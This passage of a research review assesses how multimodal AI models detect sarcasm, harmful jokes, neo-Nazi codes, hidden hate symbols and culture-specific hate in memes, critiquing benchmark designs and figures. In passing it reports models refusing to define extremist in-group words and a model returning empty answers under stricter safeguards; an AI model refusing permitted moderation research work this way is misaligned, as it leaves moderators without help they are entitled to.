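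GPT-4o-mini's d′ went from 1.46 to 1.43, so the added objects and concepts apparently did not help it tell sarcastic posts from ordinary ones. They made it more cautious about flagging posts, which raised its accuracy because it had been flagging far too many. MiniGPT and InstructBLIP became slightly better at telling the posts apart, with d′ rising from almost 0 to between 0.3 and 0.5.

Even for these models, the experiment doesn't show what helped. Wang, Zhang and Jing never added the objects or the concepts alone, and they didn't try a prompt that only asked the model to be careful. GPT-4o-mini also probably didn't need a database to connect hospitals with sickness.

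In *SEAF*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B write notes about posts with two to four images, and trained a separate classifier to judge the posts with the help of these notes. Notes giving background on the people and events in a post raised the classifier's macro-F1 by 2.26 points, to 85.96, while a complete analysis that mixed such background with descriptions of the pictures raised it by only 0.13.

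One of their examples shows why background knowledge might help. The post jokes about a presidential pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and makes sense only to someone who knows about Joe Biden's pardon of his son and Kennedy's incident with a bear in Central Park, facts that a list of everyday associations would not include.

### How readily newer models see sarcasm

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, on the same 2,409 posts. It scored 71.05%, which was lower than the score of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini when that model's prompt included objects and concepts.

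The labels may be part of the problem. According to Xu and colleagues, MMSD contains spurious cues, such as hashtags, that let a classifier guess the answer. A corrected version, MMSD2.0, removes these cues and relabels doubtful posts, which raises the number of sarcastic posts in the test set from 959 to 1,037. In results listed by Guo and colleagues, BERT, an older language model that reads only the text, scores 83.6% on the original set and 76.5% on the corrected one, so it had probably relied on the cues.

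GPT-5.4's accuracy on the corrected set was only slightly better, at 72.85%. Its average precision and recall imply that it found about 97% of the sarcastic posts but also flagged about 45% of the others. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the same tendency. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that it found 96.5% of the sarcastic posts in the original set, but only 59.4% of the posts it flagged were sarcastic.

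The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B errs in the other direction, missing many sarcastic posts. When Xu and colleagues tested it on MMSD2.0 and had it reason step by step before answering, it found only 54% of the sarcastic posts and flagged about 16% of the others. Its accuracy was 71.1%, close to GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 tells the posts apart much better, with a d′ of about 2.0 against 1.1, but loses most of this advantage by calling too many posts sarcastic. A platform that compared the two models by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

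GPT-5.4's d′ of 2.0 suggests that its low accuracy has more to do with its threshold for labelling something sarcastic than with an inability to recognise sarcasm. With a better threshold, it could in principle reach about 84% on this set, though nobody has shown that a prompt can achieve this. The annotators may also have defined sarcasm more narrowly than the model does, since people disagree about whether friendly teasing and exaggeration count.

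Wan and colleagues tested several recent models on MMSD3.0, a newer collection of posts with more than one image. GLM-4.6V did best, with a macro-F1 of 73.01. GPT-5.4 scored 68.78 and Qwen3.7-Max 67.95. All three did worse than RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which scored 79.67 after training on the task, without seeing the images. RoBERTa probably did better because it learned from about 7,600 training posts which kinds of wording the annotators tended to call sarcastic, not because it understands sarcasm better than GPT-5.4.

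### Models trained to detect sarcasm

Three systems from 2026 are designed to teach models to reason about sarcasm instead of just labelling it. All three beat untrained models, but it is less clear how much the reasoning contributes to this improvement.

ProCrit, by Xu and colleagues, consists of two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A stronger model, GLM-4.6V, produced the training material by analysing posts from whatever angles seemed useful, such as a cultural reference or an exaggerated phrase. One copy learned to write a similar analysis and a verdict, and the other learned to criticise the analysis. The first copy then writes a new analysis in response to the criticism.

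On MMSD2.0, ProCrit reached an F1 of 83.1 for the sarcastic class, compared with 61.6 for the untrained model. Xu and colleagues also trained the same model on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it reached 79.4, so ProCrit's more elaborate method added only 3.7 points of the 21.5-point gain. The critic does seem to matter, because F1 fell from 81.1 to 75.9 when the model revised its own analysis without any criticism.

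ProCrit's accuracy is 84.0%, 11 points higher than GPT-5.4's on the same posts, but its d′ is only slightly higher, at about 2.2 compared with 2.0. Training made this small model much better at distinguishing sarcastic posts. Its main advantage over GPT-5.4, though, is that its threshold for labelling a post sarcastic is roughly the same as the annotators'.

ProCrit's training on the Twitter collection also improved its performance on Reddit. On 1,004 Reddit posts that it had not trained on, it reached an F1 of 83.7, against 70.6 for the untrained model. Its first drafts scored slightly higher than the revised versions, at 84.8. The revisions found more of the sarcasm but also raised more false alarms.

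In a video, tone of voice and facial expression can reveal as much as words. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and video, on the reasoning of a larger model from the same family. The table compares the trained model's macro-F1 with that of three alternatives on two sets of clips, the English MUStARD++ and MCSD, which comes from Chinese stand-up comedy.

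| System | MUStARD++ | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 54.64 | 52.20 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, untrained | 63.13 | 64.53 |
| Support vector machine, a simple trained classifier | 70.14 | 73.66 |
| SarcasmReasoner | 72.13 | 77.09 |

The system improves greatly on the untrained model but only slightly on a much simpler classifier. The English test set has only about 180 clips, so two points amount to three or four clips. Training on English clips also helped little with Chinese ones. An earlier stage of the system scored 69.82 on the Chinese set after training on Chinese clips, but 59.68 after training on English ones.

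Li and colleagues also wanted to stop the model from inventing evidence, such as a mocking tone or an eye roll that never happened. They added a reward for evidence that a second model judged to be present in the clip. Three people then compared explanations from versions trained with and without this reward, using 50 clips from each set. For visual evidence in the English clips, they preferred the version with the reward in 55.3% of judgments and the other version in 14.0%, and the rest were ties. With the reward, the model missed less sarcasm but mistook more sincere remarks for sarcasm. An explanation can therefore describe a speaker's smile accurately and still misinterpret it.

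Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MuVaC*, built a system that writes an explanation and uses it, together with the clip, to decide whether the clip is sarcastic. The system combines BART, a small language model from 2019, with separate models for images and sound, so it is not a large language model. Its F1 on MUStARD++ was 83.2, higher than SarcasmReasoner's. The two scores are not comparable, because the researchers divided the clips and averaged F1 differently in each study.

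The most relevant result for moderation comes from MUStARD, an earlier set of 690 clips from television shows. MuVaC's F1 was 88.0 when the same characters appeared in the training and test clips, but 74.7 when it was trained on other shows and tested on *Friends*. Some characters are sarcastic much more often than others, so recognising them helps a system predict sarcasm. The change of show may also account for some of the drop. The lower figure is the better guide for platforms, which mostly have to judge people whose sense of humour they do not know.

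### Overt and covert harm in jokes

None of these tests covers whether a joke is harmful. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 short videos. The jokes and memes are in English and Arabic, and some of the videos can be understood without language. Seven annotators labelled everything as safe or harmful, and the harmful items as explicit or implicit.

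Explicit harm, such as profanity or graphic imagery, is easy to spot. Implicit harm is covert, and recognizing it takes some inference or cultural knowledge. For example, the annotators labelled as covert a joke that compares a wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The joke contains no violent words, and the reader has to infer that she is dead and buried.

The table shows the share of the harmful memes that each model found. The columns for safe memes are again calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, as the paper doesn't report them directly.

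| Model | English: covert found | English: overt found | English: safe memes flagged | Arabic: covert found | Arabic: overt found | Arabic: safe memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.7% | 88.5% | 14% | 42.0% | 47.4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 80.5% | 12% | 42.0% | 46.8% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 81.2% | 8% | 41.9% | 68.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 61.3% | 2% | 23.3% | 43.7% | under 1% |
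| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.1% | 70.1% | 9% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 detected nearly nine in ten of the overtly harmful English memes but only half of the covert ones. Sharshar and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface markers, such as visible weapons, instead of reasoning about the joke.

Another possible explanation is that the annotators and the models were given different definitions of harm. The annotation guideline counts any sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar theme "capable of causing discomfort" as harmful. The prompt for memes gives the models a narrower list, which includes hate, harassment, graphic violence and intent to demean. A model could understand a mild joke about religion perfectly and still answer "not harmful" because nothing in the joke is on this list, while the annotators would label it harmful.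 Such jokes are likely to be in the covert class, since profanity and graphic pictures are harmful by either definition.

The written jokes support this explanation to some extent. For these, models had to judge whether a joke contains "any sensitive, offensive, inappropriate, or harmful content", which is much closer to the annotators' rule. With this broader prompt, GPT-5.2 found 87.9% of the covert English jokes and 90.4% of the overt ones, and flagged only about 8% of the safe ones. The gap between covert and overt jokes was less than three points, compared with 39 for memes. But written jokes may be easier than memes, which require the model to combine words and picture. Running the broader prompt on the memes would show how much of their gap is due to the wording.

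Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on both kinds of harm. Sharshar and colleagues read its answers and found that it often treated harmful jokes as benign humour. They also suggest that its stricter safeguards lowered its scores, because it sometimes returned nothing. But they counted an empty answer as "harmful", which can only have raised the share of harmful memes it found, so its permissive reading of jokes better explains the lower scores. A model can make this error of excusing an attack because it is funny even when it understands the joke.

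In Arabic, GPT-5.2 found overt harm hardly more often than covert harm. Sharshar and colleagues suspect that some models could not properly read the text or the dialect, and so never got as far as interpreting the joke. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found more of the overt harm, shows the usual gap between overt and covert harm. The two collections also differ in ways besides language. Two-thirds of the Arabic memes are harmful, compared with 38% of the English ones. Nearly all of the English memes come from *D-HUMOR* (Kasu, Rehman and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dark humour, while the Arabic ones come from Reddit and Wikimedia Commons.

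The video results are of little use for judging the models. Because 86% of the clips are harmful, always answering "harmful" would beat the best model, GPT-5 Pro, which was right 69.4% of the time.

"Harmful" is also much broader here than in most platforms' rules on hate. One of the overt examples, a pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard, demeans nobody. The scores therefore measure whether models notice taboo subjects in jokes, and only partly whether they notice attacks on people.

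### Whether sarcasm scores predict moderation scores

Xu and colleagues give content moderation as one reason to study sarcasm, but they test only whether models can detect it. Nobody seems to have measured whether models that are better at detecting sarcasm also make fewer errors when moderating sarcastic posts.

*GOAT-Bench* (2024) tests the same models on sarcasm, hatefulness, misogyny, offensiveness and harmfulness in memes, so its results can show whether models that are good at one task tend to be good at another. But the sarcastic posts come from the Twitter collection behind MMSD, and the hateful and misogynous memes come from Hateful Memes and MAMI. Because the posts differ, the results can't show whether missing the sarcasm in a particular post leads to a wrong moderation verdict on it.

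The connection is probably weak. A sarcastic attack on immigrants and a parody of people who hate immigrants should both be labelled "sarcastic", but a moderator should remove the first and keep the second. The label doesn't identify the target, which usually determines whether a post should be removed. Many posts in the sarcasm datasets are also about topics that don't involve a protected group, such as traffic, illness or seasonal cups.

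Sarcasm also makes up only a small part of the data on implicit hate. Irony was one of the rarest types among the tweets that ElSherief and colleagues first collected. Its share may well be higher in memes, but if it is similarly low, even a perfect sarcasm detector would help with few of the cases that moderators miss.

A model's tendencies on the two tasks can even be opposite. LLaVA-1.5 labelled almost every Twitter post sarcastic, while its successor LLaVA-NeXT did not label a single English meme harmful. The versions, prompts and posts all differ, so this does not prove that the skills are unrelated. A proper test would use one set of memes that includes sincere attacks on particular groups, sarcastic attacks on the same groups, and satire of bigotry against them. The models would classify each meme as sarcastic or not, identify whom it mocks, and judge whether it breaks a stated rule.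 Researchers could then count how many wrong verdicts follow from a misread joke and how many occur even though the model interpreted the joke correctly.

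## Coded words and hate symbols

Neo-Nazis use the number 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but 88 can also be a birth year or the number of keys on a piano. A neo-Nazi who puts 88 in a username greets people who know the code, while everyone else sees a number. If a moderator objects, the user can say that he was born in 1988. Another long-documented code puts triple parentheses around a name to mark the person as Jewish.

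People often call such codes dog whistles, after the whistles that dogs can hear and humans can't. An attentive stranger can often work out sarcasm from the post itself, but the meaning of 88 is a convention that a reader has to have learned.

A model can misclassify a photograph of a man in a shirt with 88 on it for three reasons. It may fail to detect the number. It may detect the number but not connect it with the neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". Or it may make that connection but be wrong about whether the man is using the code, since 88 could be his football number. Better image recognition would help with the first failure and a list of codes with the second, but neither shows what the man intends.

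### Messages hidden in pictures

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether models notice slurs and hate symbols hidden in AI-generated optical illusions. Each picture appears to show an ordinary scene. In 1,031 of the 1,571 pictures, human annotators also noticed the hidden slur or symbol immediately. In the other 540, they found it only in an altered copy, such as a blurred or smaller one.

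The table shows how often five of the 15 tested systems flagged the messages. Q16 is an open classifier for unsafe images, the system in the second row is a commercial moderation service, and the rest are multimodal models.

| System | Slurs shown plainly | Symbols shown plainly | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
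| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

GPT-4o flagged every message shown plainly, so it missed the hidden ones because it failed to see them, not because it lacked the knowledge to flag them. The figures for the multimodal models are averages over three prompts, one of which told the model that it was looking at an illusion. Telling LLaVA-NeXT to work through the picture step by step raised its results to 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols, the best of any multimodal model.

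The models seem to have missed the hidden messages, not just failed to label them hateful. When Qu and colleagues hid harmless digits in 260 pictures and asked the models what was there, no model identified more than 9.5% of them. Blurring the hateful pictures and then adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, which also suggests that it had missed the messages. That rate covers only hateful pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones GPT-4o would flag after the same treatment. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more.

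### Memes with a known history

Most hate symbols are plainly visible. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models about 39 hateful memes. The models were versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and CogVLM, all small by current standards. Five of the memes were new at the time. The other 34 belong to five families in the hate symbol database of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. One family is the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature. Another uses the bowl haircut of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015.

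Three of the researchers rated the 12,775 answers from 1 to 5 for how informative and how sound they were. When the prompt did not include the meme's name, the models' average soundness scores ranged from 3.68 to 4.07. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models generally understand hateful memes.

This assessment is probably too generous. In one of the paper's scoring examples, an answer that describes a meme literally and misses its hateful background gets a 4 for soundness. The questions also included hints that a model moderating real posts would not get. GPT-4 wrote 20 of the 25 questions for each family, and one of them asks which community the picture negatively stereotypes.

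One model took a bowl-cut symbol for a shield with a white onion on it, but recognised the meme when the prompt included its name. For this family of memes, including the name raised the average soundness score of LLaVA's larger version from 3.20 to 4.29. The model apparently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when given only the picture. If the meme's name included Dylann Roof's, however, it was a strong hint. For the Happy Merchant, the name made almost no difference (4.19 without it and 4.17 with it). InstructBLIP did worse when given names because it tended to repeat them instead of answering the question.

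Models also gave answers that were partly right about a meme's content but wrong about its intent. One answer called the Happy Merchant "a playful way to make light of certain cultural or social stereotypes", which correctly identifies stereotypes as the subject but presents the attack as harmless fun.

Newer models can still miss hate when an image replaces people with animals, a technique Nazi propaganda used when it drew Jews as rats. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, collected 4,370 AI-generated images in which cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu toys take the place of people in racist, antisemitic or anti-Muslim scenes. GPT-5.5 flagged 73.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5%. Haiku flagged 52% of the images with pigs but only 34% of those with cats, although the scenes were largely the same.

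A system that first turned the animals back into people and then classified the picture reached an F1 of 0.962 on a mix of hateful and harmless images, compared with 0.864 for the best existing detector. This suggests that the detectors can recognise many of these stereotypes but often miss them when a cat replaces the person. Human moderators who see only the cat might miss them too, whereas the annotators had reviewed the human versions of the scenes before they labelled the images.

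### The vocabulary of extremist forums

Extremist groups also invent words. *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"; De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the language of two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. For each forum, an expert judged which of 3,050 candidate words would suggest that a person who used them belonged to the group. There were 399 such words for Stormfront and 1,401 for Incels. Seven open text models, which were versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5, then judged the same words.

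Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best on both forums, with an F1 of 64.4 for Stormfront and 80.0 for Incels. A high score was easier to get on Incels, where a program that flagged every word would get 63, compared with 23 for Stormfront. Incels users also build many words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes them easy to spot. Without these words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0.

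The researchers also had Llama 3.3 define 300 words from each forum. When the prompt contained only the word and an explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of the definitions for Incels were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct. For Stormfront, ten posts raised the share to only 73.5%, probably because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols. A reader can often guess a word's meaning from context, but not what the letters of an acronym stand for.

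A model can work out many unfamiliar codes if it is given enough examples of their use, but in moderation it often has just one post. De Kock and colleagues also point out that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models don't learn to produce it. This may leave the models unable to recognise language that a moderator has to catch. In a few cases, the models refused to define a word because it was hate speech.

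In-group words are not always hateful, so these scores measure knowledge of the vocabulary, not the ability to moderate it. The same is true of the best recent test, *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), which covers all kinds of coded language, including codes for sex and drugs. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, with four examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 81.6, DeepSeek V4 79.0 and GPT-5.4 77.1. GPT-5.4 found only 48% of the coded expressions. When the prompt also explained the general ways people build codes, it found 62% and its macro-F1 rose to 83.9, although more of the expressions it marked were wrong. Without that explanation, it had probably missed many codes that it could decode.

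Explanations also helped in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.2-3B short reports of 4,410 antisemitic incidents at American universities and asked what type of antisemitism each one involved. Adding definitions of the types raised GPT-4o's F1 for historical antisemitic tropes from 61.8 to 74.7, but made little difference for physical assault (86.8 to 87.6). The definitions may have helped more by clarifying what the label "historical antisemitism" was meant to cover than by teaching GPT-4o about tropes.

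One report describes the chalked slogan "Ye was Right", which endorses antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. In most settings, the models classified it as antisemitic expression but didn't connect it with historical tropes. However, the report explains that the slogan refers to antisemitic comments. A model given only a photograph of the three words would have to recognize the reference without that explanation.

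### Symbols that are harmful in one region

Some symbols are well known in one part of the world and mean nothing elsewhere. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of everyday scenes that look ordinary to most people but include, for example, an insulting gesture or a political code from one of six regions. Native speakers from the region confirmed that each scene was harmful there. For comparison, the benchmark also has 2,648 descriptions whose harm is recognisable anywhere.

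Qwen3.5-27B rated the harm in each description from 0 to 10, once as an expert on the region with background notes on its history and society, and once without a role or notes. Because it read text rather than looking at pictures, it couldn't just overlook a symbol. The regional scenes averaged 7.74 with the role and notes and 6.92 without them, a gap of 0.82 points, while the comparison scenes showed almost no gap. GPT-5.5 had a gap of 0.58 on the East Asian scenes and 0.25 on the comparison scenes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gaps were 0.82 and 0.18.

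A score of 6.92 suggests that the model still recognised much of the harm. The prompt named the type of harm to look for, such as religious offence, which a moderator wouldn't know in advance, so the gap could be larger in practice. However, some of the gap may come from the role rather than the notes, because the role encouraged the model to look for hidden meanings. The East Asian expert gave East Asian scenes an average of 7.67 with the right notes, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes about Europe. Relevant notes therefore raised the average by only 0.22 points, and irrelevant notes lowered it by 0.29.

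Jang and colleagues also report that 96.3% of a sample of the regional prompts got past the built-in safety filters of five image generators. These filters are meant to stop the generators from making harmful images, not to moderate posts. Since the scenes the prompts describe are harmless in most of the world, a filter with a single global standard may be right to allow many of them.

### How codes age

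A code word loses much of its use when outsiders learn to recognise it, and Firoozfar and colleagues note that people can then replace it. A successful crackdown on one code may therefore lead people to adopt another. Many new codes are existing words that keep their ordinary meanings. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "snowflake", which has become a political insult but still refers to the weather.

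New coded words are a problem for models because training data ends at a cutoff date. A code that appears after the cutoff isn't in the data. One that appeared shortly before it may be there a few times, alongside far more uses of the same word in its ordinary sense. The model may then stay in use for months or years.

Context can make up for some of this, as the forum words show. The models also scored only slightly lower on the five new memes in *From Meme to Threat* than on the older ones, although they had probably not seen the new ones in training. But five memes is a very small sample, and the scoring was lenient.

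In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 text models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 to measure the effect of time directly. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words. The training cutoff can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, after the last posts.

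Most of the fall seems to have a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became rarer. As with the two Bluesky samples, F1 is lower where violations are rarer, even if the model is just as good. The share of hateful posts can be estimated from the results of FLAN-T5-small, one of the other models, which scored zero for hateful posts in every year and apparently called everything harmless. If so, its score for harmless posts depends only on how common they were. By this calculation, about half of the posts from 2017 were hateful, but only about 30% of those from 2022.

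GPT-4o's scores can be corrected for this change. The model found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.64. The remaining decline is small and comes from the increase in false alarms.

In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined synonym. GPT-4o's verdict changed in 9.4% of cases. But most of the new words, such as "doomscrolling", were not coded words, and an ordinary synonym might also have changed some verdicts.

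The evidence of decay is stronger for older classifiers. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and others in which macro-F1 dropped by more than 10 to 15% on posts written long after the training data. None of these studies tests a current model on hateful codes that appeared after its training cutoff, the case that should worry platforms most.

### Innocent uses of the same signs

A model that treated every "88" as a Nazi greeting would wrongly flag birthdays, and also many Chinese businesses, because eight is a lucky number in China. Similarly, some white supremacists use the "OK" hand gesture as a symbol, but most people who make it just mean "OK". None of the studies above measures how often models flag harmless uses of numbers, emoji or gestures, so the best evidence comes from words.

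Matching posts against a list of banned words can produce many false positives. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Davidson and others in which this method had a false-positive rate of up to 76% when separating hate speech from merely offensive language. Language models can take context into account, but a suspicious setting may mislead them. In IYKYK, most models found more of the in-group words when they saw example posts from an extremist forum, but they also flagged more ordinary words. The word "apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, yet all ten example posts that contained it were about real helicopters.

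Halevy and colleagues tested for false alarms with harmless reports about Jewish life, such as a Passover seder or a folk dance class. Llama-3.2-3B classified 1.6% of them as antisemitic, and 13.4% when the prompt included definitions of antisemitism. GPT-4o flagged none, but it had generated the reports, which may have made them unusually easy for it to classify.

Real articles were much harder for GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the definitions and 224 student newspaper articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Expert annotators judged that 19 of the articles described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found 10 of these and wrongly flagged 27 others.

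## Differences of language and culture

People who grow up in a country pick up references that outsiders miss. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) describes a meme that reads "just in time for new year in cologne". Events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a controversy over Germany's refugee policy. German annotators judged the meme hateful, while American, Mexican, Indian and Chinese annotators, who saw the same picture with the words in their own languages, judged it harmless.

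A model may misjudge this meme because it doesn't connect Cologne with the assaults, and an encyclopedia could supply that fact. But two people who know the fact may still disagree about whether the joke is hateful, and then a platform has to decide whose view counts. Researchers often call both problems cultural bias, though more knowledge helps with only the first.

### The same 300 memes in five countries

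Bui and colleagues collected user-written captions for 45 meme pictures from an English-language website. The pictures relate to religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people, feminism and the police. The researchers removed captions that relied on wordplay, which translation would distort, and captions that made their point without the picture. They then used Google Translate to translate the rest into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations.

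At least five people from each country judged each of the final 300 memes in their own language. They all received the United Nations definition of hate speech, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. Americans labelled 51% of the memes hateful, Mexicans 55%, Germans 59%, Indians 60% and Chinese 63%.

On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%). Nationality explains only part of this disagreement, because each country's label came from only five people, and another five from the same country might have voted differently. When the researchers drew random groups of five from all the annotators, two such groups agreed on about 79% of the memes. By this comparison, nationality accounts for about 5 percentage points of the average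 disagreement and 12 points of that between Americans and Indians. Its real share may be somewhat larger, because the random groups mixed nationalities and so included some cultural disagreement.

The countries differed most over memes about transgender people, where average agreement fell to 61%. American and Chinese labels matched on only 42% of these memes, below the 50% expected from coin flips. But this category has just three pictures and probably about 20 memes.

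The researchers asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why labels from the two countries differed. Differences in social norms or in sensitivity about minorities accounted for 53.6% of the reasons. Another 31% involved historical or political background, or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. In the latter cases, as with Cologne, the annotators might have agreed if they had known the same things, so even among people, some apparent disagreements about values are differences in knowledge.

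### Whose labels the models matched

Bui and colleagues tested five large models from 2024 on every language version, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model agreed most often with the American labels.

The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with each country's labels when its prompt included the caption. The last two columns show the results of two attempts to bring it closer to local opinion. One translated the instructions, and the other kept them in English but named the country.

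| Labels from | English memes | Memes in the country's main language | Same memes, translated instructions | Same memes, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.5% | 75.5% | – | 74.3% |
| Germany | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 69.3% |
| Mexico | 69.3% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| India | 63.2% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% |
| China | 67.6% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 68.1% |

Translating the instructions changed these figures by a point or less, and naming the country lowered all of them. Even with Hindi memes and Hindi instructions, GPT-4o matched the American labels (72.8%) better than the Indian ones (64.9%).

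The count of 42 out of 50 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the combinations reuse the same five models and 300 memes. Americans also flagged the fewest memes, so a model that was just reluctant to flag would tend to match them best. However, such a model should match the Chinese labels worst, and GPT-4o matched those better than the Indian ones. The choice of memes probably matters too, because they came from an English-language site and Americans are likely to know more of the references than Indians or Chinese do.

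GPT-4o matched the American and Indian labels about as often as a human majority from another country did. The German majority agreed with the American labels on 78% of the memes, hardly more often than GPT-4o did. The American majority agreed with the Indian labels on 67%, against about 63% for GPT-4o. The model was therefore not much worse than a group of Americans at predicting Indian opinion, but it could still remove an Indian user's post that most Indians would accept.

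### What a single "correct" label leaves out

All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes, four agreed on another 30%, and they split three to two on the remaining 26%. A model that gives one verdict per meme can therefore match the five sets of labels at most about 84% of the time on average, by always choosing the majority label (0.44 × 100% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.26 × 60%).

A benchmark usually has one set of labels, so a model's score depends on who wrote them. A model that reproduced every verdict of the Indian majority would score a mediocre 67% on the American labels. Its errors would look like failures to understand hate speech, although hundreds of millions of people might agree with its verdicts.

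A vote among countries doesn't solve this. It would label the Cologne meme harmless by four to one, but annotators in the four majority countries probably didn't get the reference. When people disagree because some of them lack a fact, the informed minority should prevail. That reason to prefer one side doesn't apply when they all know the facts but have different norms.

It would be better to explain the background to all the annotators before they vote. If this resolved their disagreement about a meme, the cause would have been a lack of knowledge, and a model's failure on that meme would be a real error. Where annotators still disagreed, a platform could set a more detailed rule for everyone or allow different verdicts in different countries. Bui and colleagues' short definition was evidently not detailed enough to settle these cases, because all the annotators had it and still disagreed.

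### References that models lack

Memes that attack nobody are useful for measuring missing knowledge, because the correct interpretation doesn't depend on what counts as hate. One meme in MemeBench, by Wang and colleagues, shows the ancient Chinese official Zhuge Liang mourning his rival Zhou Yu while holding an Oscar statuette, which means that his grief is an act. A model described the picture correctly but didn't recognise the scene, and explained the meme as a comment on political scheming.

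Gemini 3.1 Pro fully explained 76.7% of the English memes in this test and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. GPT-5.6 Terra fully explained 36.5% and 22.3%. The two groups of memes come from different websites, so the Chinese ones may be harder. But the gap was mainly in identifying characters and in background knowledge, and much less in describing the picture.

*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 memes, about a third each in Bengali, Hindi and English. Thirteen models explained the memes, first from the picture alone and then with a short note on the cultural background. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded a selection of the explanations from 1 to 5, and its grades closely tracked those of human raters.

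Without the note, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 1.98 on the Bengali memes and 3.04 on the English ones. With it, the averages rose to 3.64 and 3.95, which closed most of the gap between the languages. The larger GPT-5 Mini's Bengali average rose from 3.54 to 4.33 with the note. On another 54 memes in regional Bengali dialects, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did clearly worse than on standard Bengali, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

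These gains probably overstate how much the models learned from the notes. The annotators who explained the jokes also wrote the notes, and some notes may already explain the joke. With notes, the small Qwen3-VL-2B wrote explanations of the English memes that were closer to the human ones than Gemini 2.5 Pro's were, perhaps because it repeated the notes. Dipto and colleagues also left out hateful and political memes. Their results show that models miss South Asian references, but not how many wrong moderation decisions follow. The regional scenes in CuRSE-Bench come closer to measuring that.

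### Translating a caption before judging it

The Multi3Hate memes started out in English, so they can't show how models handle memes made for an audience in another language. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The Arabic memes, for example, focus on political propaganda, and the Spanish ones on abuse in Mexico, including machismo and contempt for the lower classes.

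The researchers used these memes to test the common shortcut of translating foreign posts into English and then judging the translation. They used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages and gave the translations to the models. Both strong and weak models scored highest when the caption stayed in its original language.

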